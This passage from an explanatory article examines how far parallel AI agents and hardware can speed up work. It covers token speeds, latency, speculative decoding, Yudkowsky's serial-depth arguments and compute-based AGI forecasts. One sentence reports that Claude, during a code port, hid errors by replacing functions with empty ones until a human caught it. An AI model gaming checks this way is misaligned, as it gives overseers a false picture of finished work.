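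Nobody timed a single agent on the same job, so the port's speed-up is unknown. If 64 agents had been busy for all 11 days, they would have done 704 agent-days of work, which is nearly two years for one agent. The true figure must be lower, because the record of changes has long quiet periods and at least half the agents in each group were reviewing. A single agent would also have avoided the collisions.

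### What makes a task divide well

The results for both single models and teams of agents suggest that the benefit of working in parallel depends on how independent the parts of a task are, how easy the work is to check, and how much context the workers have to share.

Splitting a job among parallel agents gives a smaller speed-up and adds more total work when each agent has to work out the same context. Suppose a job has eight independent parts that take 10,000 tokens each, and every part depends on a shared plan that takes 5,000 tokens to work out. One agent needs 85,000 tokens. If eight agents each work out the plan for themselves, the job takes as long as writing 15,000 tokens, a speed-up of 5.7, but the total work rises to 120,000 tokens. If the plan takes 40,000 tokens, the speed-up is only 2.4, and the total work rises from 120,000 tokens to 400,000.

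One agent could work out the plan and pass it to the rest, as Sumner did with his guide. The others then don't have to repeat the work, but they still have to wait for the plan, and it helps only while it stays valid. Kim and colleagues cite research in which agents' views of a task's state overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. When each action changes the situation, agents have to keep updating one another, and a short message leaves out much of what its author knew.

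Quick checks can partly make up for a lack of independence. A search through ten dependent choices is easy when a program can test each one, even though they have to be made in order. Without such a check, extra samples help only if the right answer is already the most common one. Checks also let a team keep going after mistakes. During the Bun port, Claude at one point made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty ones. Sumner noticed because he was reading the outputs, and he changed the reviewers' instructions so they would reject such workarounds.

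Plans for the real world often can't be checked quickly. A program can test a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a negotiating strategy or a new factory will work. An AGI could still use a world model to compare many such plans in parallel, but the comparison would be only as reliable as the model's predictions. If every copy of the AGI used the same model, a vote among thousands of copies would repeat the model's mistakes.

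## How fast a planning AI could think and act

Engineers distinguish latency, the time one answer takes, from throughput, the number of answers a system completes in a given time. If each copy of a planning AI needs ten minutes for a decision, a hundred copies can make 600 decisions an hour, but each decision still takes ten minutes. More processors nearly always raise throughput. They lower latency only while the work for a single decision can be split further into independent parts. After that, latency depends on how fast the hardware runs the steps that must happen in order and how long the AI waits for the outside world.

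### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times per second, while the connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times per second. This difference doesn't imply that an AI must think millions of times as fast as a person, as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay on LessWrong, explains.

A chip does very little in one clock tick. On an Nvidia A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds. For each token it writes, a language model with 100 layers does at least two multiplications per layer, one after another. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens per second.

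Services have since passed that speed, which the essay's own figures show was possible. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. But multiplications that small leave most of the chip idle, so the limit of 50 tokens per second was partly due to cost.

Memory speed is often a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. A GPU stores the model's weights (its parameters) in memory outside the processor and has to move them to the processor again for every token, as the AI chip maker Cerebras (2026) explains. If a model uses 50 billion one-byte weights per token and the memory delivers 5 trillion bytes per second, moving the weights takes 10 milliseconds. The model then can't write more than 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Designers can reduce the amount of data moved by using only part of the network for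 each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

### What batches and extra chips do to latency

A chip can use each weight it fetches for a whole batch of requests, just as it does for a batch of Go positions. In the example, suppose the arithmetic for one request takes 0.1 milliseconds and overlaps with fetching the weights. The chip can then process up to 100 requests in the same 10 milliseconds. This raises total throughput from 100 to 10,000 tokens per second, while each request still advances at 100 tokens per second. With 200 requests, the arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds, so total throughput stays at 10,000 tokens per second and each request slows to 50. Batching therefore suits a planner that explores many branches at once, but it never speeds up a single chain of reasoning.

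Splitting the model over several chips speeds up a single chain, up to a point. Each chip fetches only its share of the weights, but the chips have to synchronise after every layer, and Cerebras notes that each added chip makes this step slower. Suppose one token takes 40 milliseconds on one chip, the work divides evenly, and synchronisation adds 0.1 milliseconds for each chip used. With 20 chips, a token takes 2 milliseconds of work and 2 of synchronisation, so the model runs ten times as fast. Adding chips beyond 20 slows it down again, to 5 milliseconds per token with 40 chips and 10.4 with 100.

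Cerebras gets around much of this by using a whole silicon wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 processor cores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and passes only the intermediate results between them. A token still goes through the wafers in order, so they don't work on it at the same time, but together they have enough fast memory to hold all the weights. The newsletter article *Cerebras* points out that this kind of memory takes up far more space per gigabyte than the type GPUs use and costs much more.

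### Token speeds in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how fast they write through their developers' ordinary services. Its *LLM Leaderboard* showed the leading models writing about 80 to 100 tokens per second in October 2026. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 103 tokens per second for the Anthropic model that ranked first in November.

Language models run several times faster on low-latency hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a service, open to a limited group of customers, that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, ran on Cerebras chips at 981 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis verified that figure, which was 6.7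 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based provider.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max), ordinary service | 79 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), ordinary service | 83 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max), ordinary service | 97 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), ordinary service | 103 | Artificial Analysis |
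| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware | 981 | VentureBeat |

The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's figure is a maximum, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that the company published no method for working out how many requests reach it. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a smaller speedup that customers can buy, a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token.

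Token speed is a poor guide to how long a decision takes, because the amount of reasoning varies far more. On Artificial Analysis's October list, GPT-6 Astra began its answer after 2 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and after 237 seconds at its highest, and its score on the company's intelligence index rose from 43 to 57. Only the last two points came from moving from the "high" setting to "max", which lengthened the wait from 38 seconds to 237. Claude Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to start its answer at its highest setting, enough time to write about 24,000 tokens of reasoning at 103 tokens per second.

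Reading the input takes time too. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured how long four models took to begin replying with reasoning switched off. The delay grew roughly in proportion to input length for two Claude models, and faster than that for two versions of GPT-5.6. A planner that rereads a long record before every step can therefore slow down as the record grows, unless it can reuse the processing from earlier readings.

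### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a single chain of reasoning by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model can check them together because, like the tokens of a question, they are all available before the pass begins. The program keeps the predicted tokens before the first one the large model rejects, replaces that one with a token from the large model, and repeats the process from there. With the right rule for accepting predictions, the output is statistically the same as if the large model had generated every token.

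Suppose the small model guesses four tokens at a time, and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were right. Counting the token that the large model adds itself, each pass produces an average of

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens

If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, and the speed-up is 2.8. Guessing 20 tokens at a time would lower the speed-up to about 2.5. A round would take twice as long as an ordinary pass, but the average would rise only to 4.95, because a long run of correct guesses is unlikely.

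Speculative decoding saves time by doing work that it may have to throw away. The extra checking adds little time when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory, but adds more when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. DeepSeek offers an optional speculative decoding module for V4 Pro that increases the model's total size from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters.

### One decision from start to finish

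The time a decision takes is roughly the number of model calls that must happen in order, multiplied by the time per call, plus any waiting for the outside world. Suppose a planning AI runs a delivery company and a lorry breaks down. The AI builds a new plan in ten rounds. In each round it writes 2,000 tokens about each of 20 possible changes and keeps the best one as the starting point for the next round. It needs a driver to answer a message before it can act on the plan.

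With 20 copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens per second, a round takes 20 seconds. If the driver answers ten minutes after the AI finishes planning, the decision takes 13 minutes and 20 seconds. The other rows of the table each change one thing:

| Setup | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies, 100 tokens per second, reply in 10 minutes | 3 min 20 s | 10 min | 13 min 20 s |
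| 1 copy | 66 min 40 s | 10 min | 76 min 40 s |
| 200 copies | 3 min 20 s | 10 min | 13 min 20 s |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 20 s | 10 min | 10 min 20 s |
| Reply in 1 minute | 3 min 20 s | 1 min | 4 min 20 s |
| Reply in 1 day | 3 min 20 s | 24 h | 24 h 3 min 20 s |

Going from one copy to 20 saves more than an hour, but adding another 180 saves no further time. The extra copies could compare more changes in each round, which might improve the plan but wouldn't produce it sooner. Chips that are ten times as fast save three minutes, which is a large share of the total time if the driver answers at once and almost none of it if the answer takes a day.

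Spare copies can also plan for different answers in advance. If the AI messages the driver at the start, it can prepare one plan for a yes and another for a no while it waits. The decision then takes about ten minutes on the original chips, slightly less than on the fast chips without this preparation. This works only if the AI can predict the possible answers and there aren't many of them.

Tests on real tasks show a similar limit. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras hardware with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. On Cerebras hardware, the model could write tokens up to 14 times as fast, but it finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast and a set of difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If it wrote 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks, and 8% on the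 exam questions, was spent on steps that faster writing didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast writing would then make the professional tasks less than nine times as fast. If the model's average speed was below the maximum, those shares would be smaller and the limit higher. Cerebras sells the hardware and ran the comparison itself.

A better model can also finish the same task in less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations of tasks where a model operates a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

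### Serial depth and why more minds don't replace time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the difference between time and processors to whole civilisations. He was asking whether an AI that could improve its own design would keep getting better at an increasing rate. He describes time as "serial causal depth", the ability of events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to release new chips twice as fast, from which he infers that the company expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it has yet to make. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

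Human neurons can fire only about 100 times per second, so anything a person does in about a second can involve at most about 100 steps in a row, although billions of neurons may take part in each step. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. A computer processor of 2013, by contrast, could run about 10^14 steps in sequence in a day. That is about 100 times the number of remarks in a conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds (about 10^12).

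A language model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens per second computes 10,000 layers in sequence each second, or 100 times the brain's limit. This doesn't mean that it thinks 100 times as fast, because one layer may do less useful work than one step in the brain, and a model may need thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance. Kasparov examined perhaps two moves per second and still nearly matched Deep Blue. A computation with few sequential steps can evidently achieve a lot if it runs enough operations in parallel and the brain has had years of practice.

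At 17, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every 18 months were doing the research. By 2013 he no longer thought that faster hardware would be an important continuing factor in an AI's self-improvement. The serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI would spread to existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

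He still expected AI to think very fast at some point. He thought the first human-designed AI would probably waste many serial steps, and that removing the waste could speed it up hugely, perhaps only once. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump from about 54 to 750 tokens per second partly fits his view. The speedup came from hardware, but mainly from moving the weights closer to the processors rather than from a faster clock, and designers can't keep repeating that move.

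### Kasparov versus the World

Yudkowsky's best-known example of how poorly minds combine their abilities is a chess game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. By Yudkowsky's count, the voters had about 10,000 times as many synapses (connections between brain cells) as Kasparov, but he won after four months and 62 moves.

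Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to Kasparov's thoughts. He wrote that this weakens the evidence "substantially". The game was weak evidence about parallel thinking anyway, because it was a single game and most of the voters were not strong enough players to contribute much. It does show that having many players helped to some extent, since the team played far better than its strongest individual members.

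Yudkowsky expects copies of an AI to work together better than people do. People have to explain their ideas in words, and each newcomer needs years of education. An AI could copy a skill to all the other copies, or share a half-finished analysis with a hundred of them so that each could explore a variation. Programs can already do the second with language models by starting a hundred branches from the same stored state, although they usually have to combine the results as text.

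Yudkowsky also believes that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, and he considers two explanations. If discoveries have to build on one another, a million copies of an AI would face the same limit. If the cause is how people organise research, such as a few leaders getting most of the attention and funding, the copies might avoid it. He finds the second explanation more plausible, though he says the sociology of science is not his field. The coordination losses that Kim and colleagues measured in teams of agents suggest that at least some of the problem is not specific to people.

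### Many copies at human speed

An AI that thought no faster than a person could still get a lot done. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that total computation is a better measure of cognitive ability than the speed of one chain of steps. It estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, roughly as many as an Nvidia H100 GPU. On that estimate, if a company's software used 100,000 of these GPUs as well as a brain uses its neurons, the company would have the equivalent of a large research workforce.

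Copies would also have more time for work whose steps must be done in order, even without thinking any faster. A copy that works around the clock puts in 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a typical employee, so it could finish a month of such work in about a week.

Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a thousand Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. The models differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much the number of agents helped. The job also resembled the Bun port, since mathematicians had already found the proof and a program could check each part. Finding a new proof would probably be harder to divide among agents.

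### Waiting for experiments and other people

Some work depends on events that take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a battery company needs three months to find out how a new design ages. It can test a thousand designs at once, but if each round of designs depends on the results of the last, four rounds of testing take a year. An AI that designed each round in a second instead of a week would save about a month in total, and making it even faster would make no noticeable difference.

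Such delays matter more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated by the lack of telescope time. Particle physics has to wait for accelerators, while progress in pure mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking. He also argues that a laboratory that closes at night can't be limited mainly by its instruments, because otherwise the staff would keep them running. OpenAI describes a case in which faster thinking does help. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and it expects Ultrafast mode to let them repeat this cycle several times a day.

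An AI held back by its instruments has a strong reason to build better ones. Yudkowsky concedes that building them is slow, but suggests that an AI might find a shortcut. If it could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, it could order custom proteins from laboratories and use them to build molecular machines. He mentions laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. A model writing 750 tokens per second could write 194 million tokens in that time, so it would have plenty of time to plan the next order. Ten orders that each depended on the last would still take 30 days.

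Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology to follow "very soon" after a purely intellectual solution to protein structure prediction. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of that problem, though it learned from decades of laboratory measurements. The kind of nanotechnology he described has not followed. This counts against his prediction, but not decisively, because designing a working molecular machine requires much more than predicting a protein's shape.

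People also take time to react, which can help or hinder a fast planner. In a contest, it may be able to act several times before its opponents respond. Yudkowsky suggests that governments need weeks or months to react, and individuals seconds or minutes. But a planner that needs someone's agreement has to wait for it. An AI can negotiate with a hundred suppliers at once, but if one of them takes a day to answer each offer, five rounds with that supplier will take five days.

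## What serial limits would mean for hardware-based timelines

Some forecasts predict that AGI will arrive when its developers can afford enough computing power. They measure that power as a total number of arithmetic operations, regardless of whether the operations run in parallel or one after another. If AGI depends on long chains of steps that must run in order, these forecasts could be too early, because most of the recent growth in computing power has come from doing more operations at once.

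### Forecasts that count operations

The oldest hardware-based forecasts compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a human brain performs per second. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each settled on the late 2020s.

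Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked at the computation needed to train an AI instead of the speed needed to run one. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it could fall short of full AGI. Nobody knows how much training it would take, so Cotra made six estimates from biology:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median operations | Weight |
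|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 20% |
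| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improved it. The medians are Cotra's, and the weights come from a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. The other 10% covers the chance that all six estimates are too low.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could pay for this much computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would double every two years from 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Her median date was about 2050. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she called affordability a proxy for when transformative AI would arrive, and said such AI might not arrive this way at all.

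Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the method behind Cotra's forecast held up much better than the date it produced. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's later figures put the growth at 10.7-fold, the product of a 3.6-fold increase in computation and a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later model of the same type, the model gave a date of 2030.

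A current example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa's median forecast is that in 2032 AI will become able to do more than 99% of the work of AI research and development. He assumes that the odds of automation grow as a power of effective compute, where the odds are the share *f* of tasks that AI can do divided by the share it can't.

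If the odds grow as the cube root of effective compute, which is within Kwa's range, then going from half the tasks to 99% raises the odds from 1 to 99, and effective compute must grow by a factor of 99³, or about 970,000. Kwa's starting growth rates are 2.6-fold a year for computation and fivefold a year for software efficiency, or 13-fold combined. At that rate, the increase takes about 5.4 years. The calculation would be the same for one extremely fast processor as for millions of slow ones.

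*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) similarly links computation to a different measure of progress, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. It too counts the computation for training and experiments in operations.

### What the count leaves out

The evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal history by about 10^25 operations per second in all the brains alive at once. A planet with ten times as many animals and a tenth of the time would give the same total, although natural selection would have acted over only a tenth as many successive generations.

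The neural network anchors combine width and depth in the same way. Cotra's formula is

training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

where *F* is the number of operations for each second of experience, *H* is the horizon in seconds and *P* is the number of parameters. The last three symbols give the number of separate pieces of experience the network has to learn from, with *K* about 1,700 and *α* about 0.8.

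Cotra uses this formula to estimate the cost of training a network to learn new video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, a network that has 3 billion parameters and performs 10^11 operations per second of play would need about 65 billion hours of play. That is 2.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost around $200 million at Cotra's prices.

Training time depends on how the work is arranged. If the network plays a million games at once and its developers update it after each hour of play, training takes 65,000 consecutive updates. That would take more than seven years at human speed and 65 hours at a thousand times human speed, with the same number of operations in both cases. Extra processors could play more games per update, but they would shorten the training only if larger batches made each update more useful.

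Cotra noticed the problem, although the formula has no term for it. She writes in a footnote that the long-horizon version would need thousands of passes through the network per second to finish training in a reasonable time. She expects between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes per second to be enough to run at human speed. At the A100 timings in the previous section, a 100-layer network could make at most about 1,100 passes per second, even if every multiplication were as small as possible. The long-horizon anchor, which requires the second-most compute, may therefore also need serial speeds at or beyond the limit of ordinary GPUs.

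### Clock speeds and clusters

Until about 2005, smaller transistors made processors both faster and more parallel because of what engineers call Dennard scaling. A circuit's power use is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed. If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 0.7, capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power in half the area, so the chip gets no hotter.

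This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinking and faster clock would double the heat per unit of area. Designers therefore kept clock speeds roughly level and used the extra transistors to add cores. Intel's processors went from 90 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 42-fold increase. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz, 1.6 times the 2004 figure. Single-thread performance has grown by more than this because each core does more per clock cycle, but by far less than it would have at the old pace.

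Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train AI grew about ten billion-fold between 2010 and 2022. More recent growth, which Epoch AI puts at 3.6-fold a year, comes from higher spending, cheaper operations and longer training runs. Longer runs allow more sequential steps, but higher spending mostly buys more chips, and operations have become cheaper largely because chips do more of them at once.

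The task in the earlier example has 1,000,000 steps of work and a span of 10,000, so Brent's bound is 20,000 steps on 100 processors. On 12,500 processors, the bound is 80 + 10,000, or 10,080 steps. So 125 times the hardware roughly halves the bound, as would doubling the speed of each of the original 100 processors. At Kwa's starting rate of 2.6-fold a year, a 125-fold increase takes about five years.

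A forecast based on operation counts would treat those five years as 125-fold progress. That would be right if developers used the larger machine for a wider task. On 12,500 processors, a task with 125 times the work and the same span of 10,000 would still finish within the original 20,000 steps. Forecasts of this kind therefore assume that wider computations bring AGI closer, as larger networks and more training data have so far.

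### Would a serial limit make the forecasts too early?

hardlyrandom thinks that forecasters overestimate future computing power, because single chips no longer improve as they did and Amdahl's law limits the gain from buying more. Forecasts can also be optimistic without appearing to be. "Moore's law, but 50% slower" sounds cautious. If computing power used to double every two years, it would still grow 32-fold in 20 years at half that rate. If Moore's law stopped completely, it would not grow at all.

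hardlyrandom adds a more speculative doubt about algorithms. In some well-defined problems, progress is rapid for years even though researchers have strong reasons to think it can't go beyond a certain point. They have proved, for example, that all the known ways of multiplying matrices have limits. AI has few results of this kind, but that may only be because nobody has defined the problem precisely enough to prove one.

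Another forum user replied that Amdahl's law is not much of a problem for AI, because brains are intelligent and far more parallel than any processor. They added that a serial computer can always run a parallel algorithm one step at a time, but converting a serial algorithm into a parallel one may be very inefficient. hardlyrandom answered that a brain corresponds to a finished AI in use, and that evolution, which produced the brain, was very serial.

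The reply shows that a general intelligence can run on slow, massively parallel hardware, as the hundred-step rule in the previous section also suggests. It doesn't show how long it takes to find such an intelligence. The other user argued that evolution contributed only a small fraction of what a brain learns. hardlyrandom disagreed, and added that the size of a brain's description is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find one. The other user replied that whatever evolution passed on has to fit in the genome, which is about 750 megabytes. This doesn't answer the point about computation, because even a short description can be very hard to find, just as a password of a few characters can take years to guess.

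Evolution shows that a very serial process can produce intelligence, but it is weak evidence that no shorter process will. The rejoinder would be decisive if developers had to repeat evolution in order, because simulating 600 million years of it at a thousand times real speed would take 600,000 years, however many processors they used. But evolution is only one way to find a good design, and probably a slow one. Developers use gradients, which show how to change every parameter to improve the network's performance. Gwern puts current language-model training at hundreds of thousands of large updates, compared with hundreds of millions of generations for evolution.

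### Building programs to suit the hardware

In the Foresight Institute post cited at the start, Hall thought that intelligence was probably parallel enough that the hardware for AI was "basically here". He noted that the brain matches patterns in parallel and that much of its work is vision, which suits graphics chips. So he urged researchers to get to work on the software.

Hall was right about the type of hardware, since GPUs became the main machines for AI. But his argument doesn't support his conclusion about the amount, because even if a task divides well among processors, the existing ones may be too few. He wrote when programmers were starting to use graphics chips for scientific computing, and training has since used far more computation. Better software might have needed much less, but the chess experiments with old computers don't show whether researchers could have discovered it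 without larger machines.

Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, gives a more practical reason to discount Amdahl's law. When challenged on his claim that an AGI could increase its abilities by acquiring more processors, he accepted that the law applies but pointed out that researchers can replace a serial design with a more parallel one. They did this when they moved from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network reads a 1,000-word text in 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A transformer with 60 layers processes all the words together in only 60 consecutive steps.

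The serial share in Amdahl's formula therefore depends partly on the algorithm's design. Hardware influences that design, because a method that can make full use of a large cluster gets more computation and tends to outperform an otherwise slightly better method that can't. But a redesign can move the serial work instead of removing it. A transformer, for example, learns from all the tokens in a text in parallel but still generates text one token at a time. It also does less serial computation in a single pass over a long text than a recurrent network would, so it may have to write out intermediate steps to compensate.

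### Training and use

A serial limit on use makes an AI slow to answer, but one on training can keep it from being built by a given date. Search during training can be split across many processors and can partly replace search during use.

In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern considers what would happen if training became highly serial, and puts the probability at less than 25%. Researchers might find a training method that learns from far fewer examples but doesn't divide well among machines. They might return to recurrent designs, or find that billions of small updates work better than hundreds of thousands of large ones. A carefully chosen example might teach a network so much that adding others to the same batch would be nearly useless.

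A cluster of GPUs would be the wrong hardware for a serial method. Gwern estimates that current training methods can use perhaps a million GPUs before communication and Amdahl's law eliminate the gain from adding more. A serial method might use a few dozen or a hundred, and adding more would only slow it down. Ordinary processors run serial code well but are too general for the neural network arithmetic the method would still require. The best machine would be a single chip that runs and updates one network as fast as possible, and Gwern names Cerebras as the company closest to making one. In one of Cerebras's own examples, each step of solving a set of equations took 28 microseconds on its chip and about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster of ordinary processors.

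Suppose the best training run needs about 16 billion serial updates. A chip that takes one millisecond per update would finish in half a year, but a competitor whose GPUs take 50 milliseconds would need 25 years. Adding GPUs wouldn't speed up this run, so the competitor would have to buy faster chips, accept a very wasteful parallel version, or give up. Gwern thinks a company spending $100 billion on GPUs should spend at least $100 million insuring itself against this risk.

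This scenario would not necessarily delay AGI. Developers would adopt the serial method only if it beat the parallel ones, so discovering it could bring AGI forward for whoever had the right chips. AGI would come later than forecast only if parallel methods stopped improving before they reached it and the serial method took a long time to find or run. So far, customers have wanted the fast chips mainly for running trained models, as with OpenAI's Ultrafast service.

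If training turns into a search for good examples to learn from, Gwern expects GPU clusters to remain suitable. A company might have paid about 20% too much to put all its chips in one place, since machines spread across many sites could have done the search.

### Amdahl's law in AI research

Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) applies the law to the tasks that make up AI research rather than to processors. *AI 2027* is an AI Futures Project scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of improving AI. Newman treats whatever research work AI has not yet sped up as the serial part. That work could hold back progress even if every program in the laboratory ran perfectly in parallel.

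METR's note has a formula for this kind of limit. If AI does a share *f* of research tasks almost instantly and people do the rest, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 when AI does 90% of tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Kwa then discounts the extra labour heavily, because parallel work by people and AI systems can't fully replace research that has to happen in order. With a typical discount from his range, 100 times the labour speeds up software progress only about 2.5 times if nothing else changes. His model also gives computation diminishing returns, but it applies the same discount to faster chips as to more chips.

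In December 2025 the AI Futures Project also pushed back its median date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Its forecasters therefore allow for bottlenecks among research tasks, but not for the possibility that a single training run or decision requires too long a chain of sequential steps.

### When a serial limit would delay AGI

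A serial limit would delay AGI only if every workable route included a chain of dependent steps too long to finish in reasonable time, approximate or more parallel substitutes fell short, and chips with higher serial speed couldn't make up the difference. The circuit game shows that problems requiring such chains exist in theory. In practice, Astral Codex Ten attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 largely to giant data centres, which is the opposite of what a binding serial limit would produce. It also says AI systems can already do many tasks that take people hours and are close to managing a full day's work.

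That record is good evidence against a serial limit on the skills AI has gained so far, but weaker evidence about skills that take months of experience to judge, such as running a company. Cotra's long-horizon anchor covers the possibility that those skills do face such a limit. Developers may be able to avoid it by rewarding good work at each stage instead of waiting for the final result. Cotra also suggests training a model on short steps of reasoning, composing them into a long chain or a large tree search, and teaching the model to imitate the outcome.

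Even a real limit on hardware might not stop progress. If extra processors stopped helping but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would take about 12.6 years to grow a million-fold, compared with 5.8 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year. The actual delay would probably be longer, since researchers need computation to test new algorithms. Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, and a serial limit on training would be such a wall.

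A serial limit could also slow an AGI without delaying its arrival, if developers can train it on schedule but each hard decision takes a long chain of reasoning. A plan that needed 10 million tokens generated one after another would take 28 hours at 100 tokens per second. Current models already show a mild form of this, since their highest reasoning settings score better but take minutes to begin an answer. Faster chips and shorter reasoning have helped so far. If they stopped helping, the first AGI could still arrive on the forecast date, but research would speed up less afterwards. Kwa's model assumes that AI always finishes automated tasks fast enough not to delay the people doing the rest.

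Serial limits would cause neither delay nor slowness if each chain were short compared with the total work, or if its steps were so fast that its length didn't matter. If the task with 1,000,000 steps of work had a span of 10 instead of 10,000, going from 100 processors to 12,500 would cut the bound from 10,010 steps to 90, so 125 times the hardware would make it about 111 times as fast. Language-model training has been much closer to this case, since each update uses a large batch of text that many chips can process together. This will remain true only while larger batches and larger networks keep improving the result.
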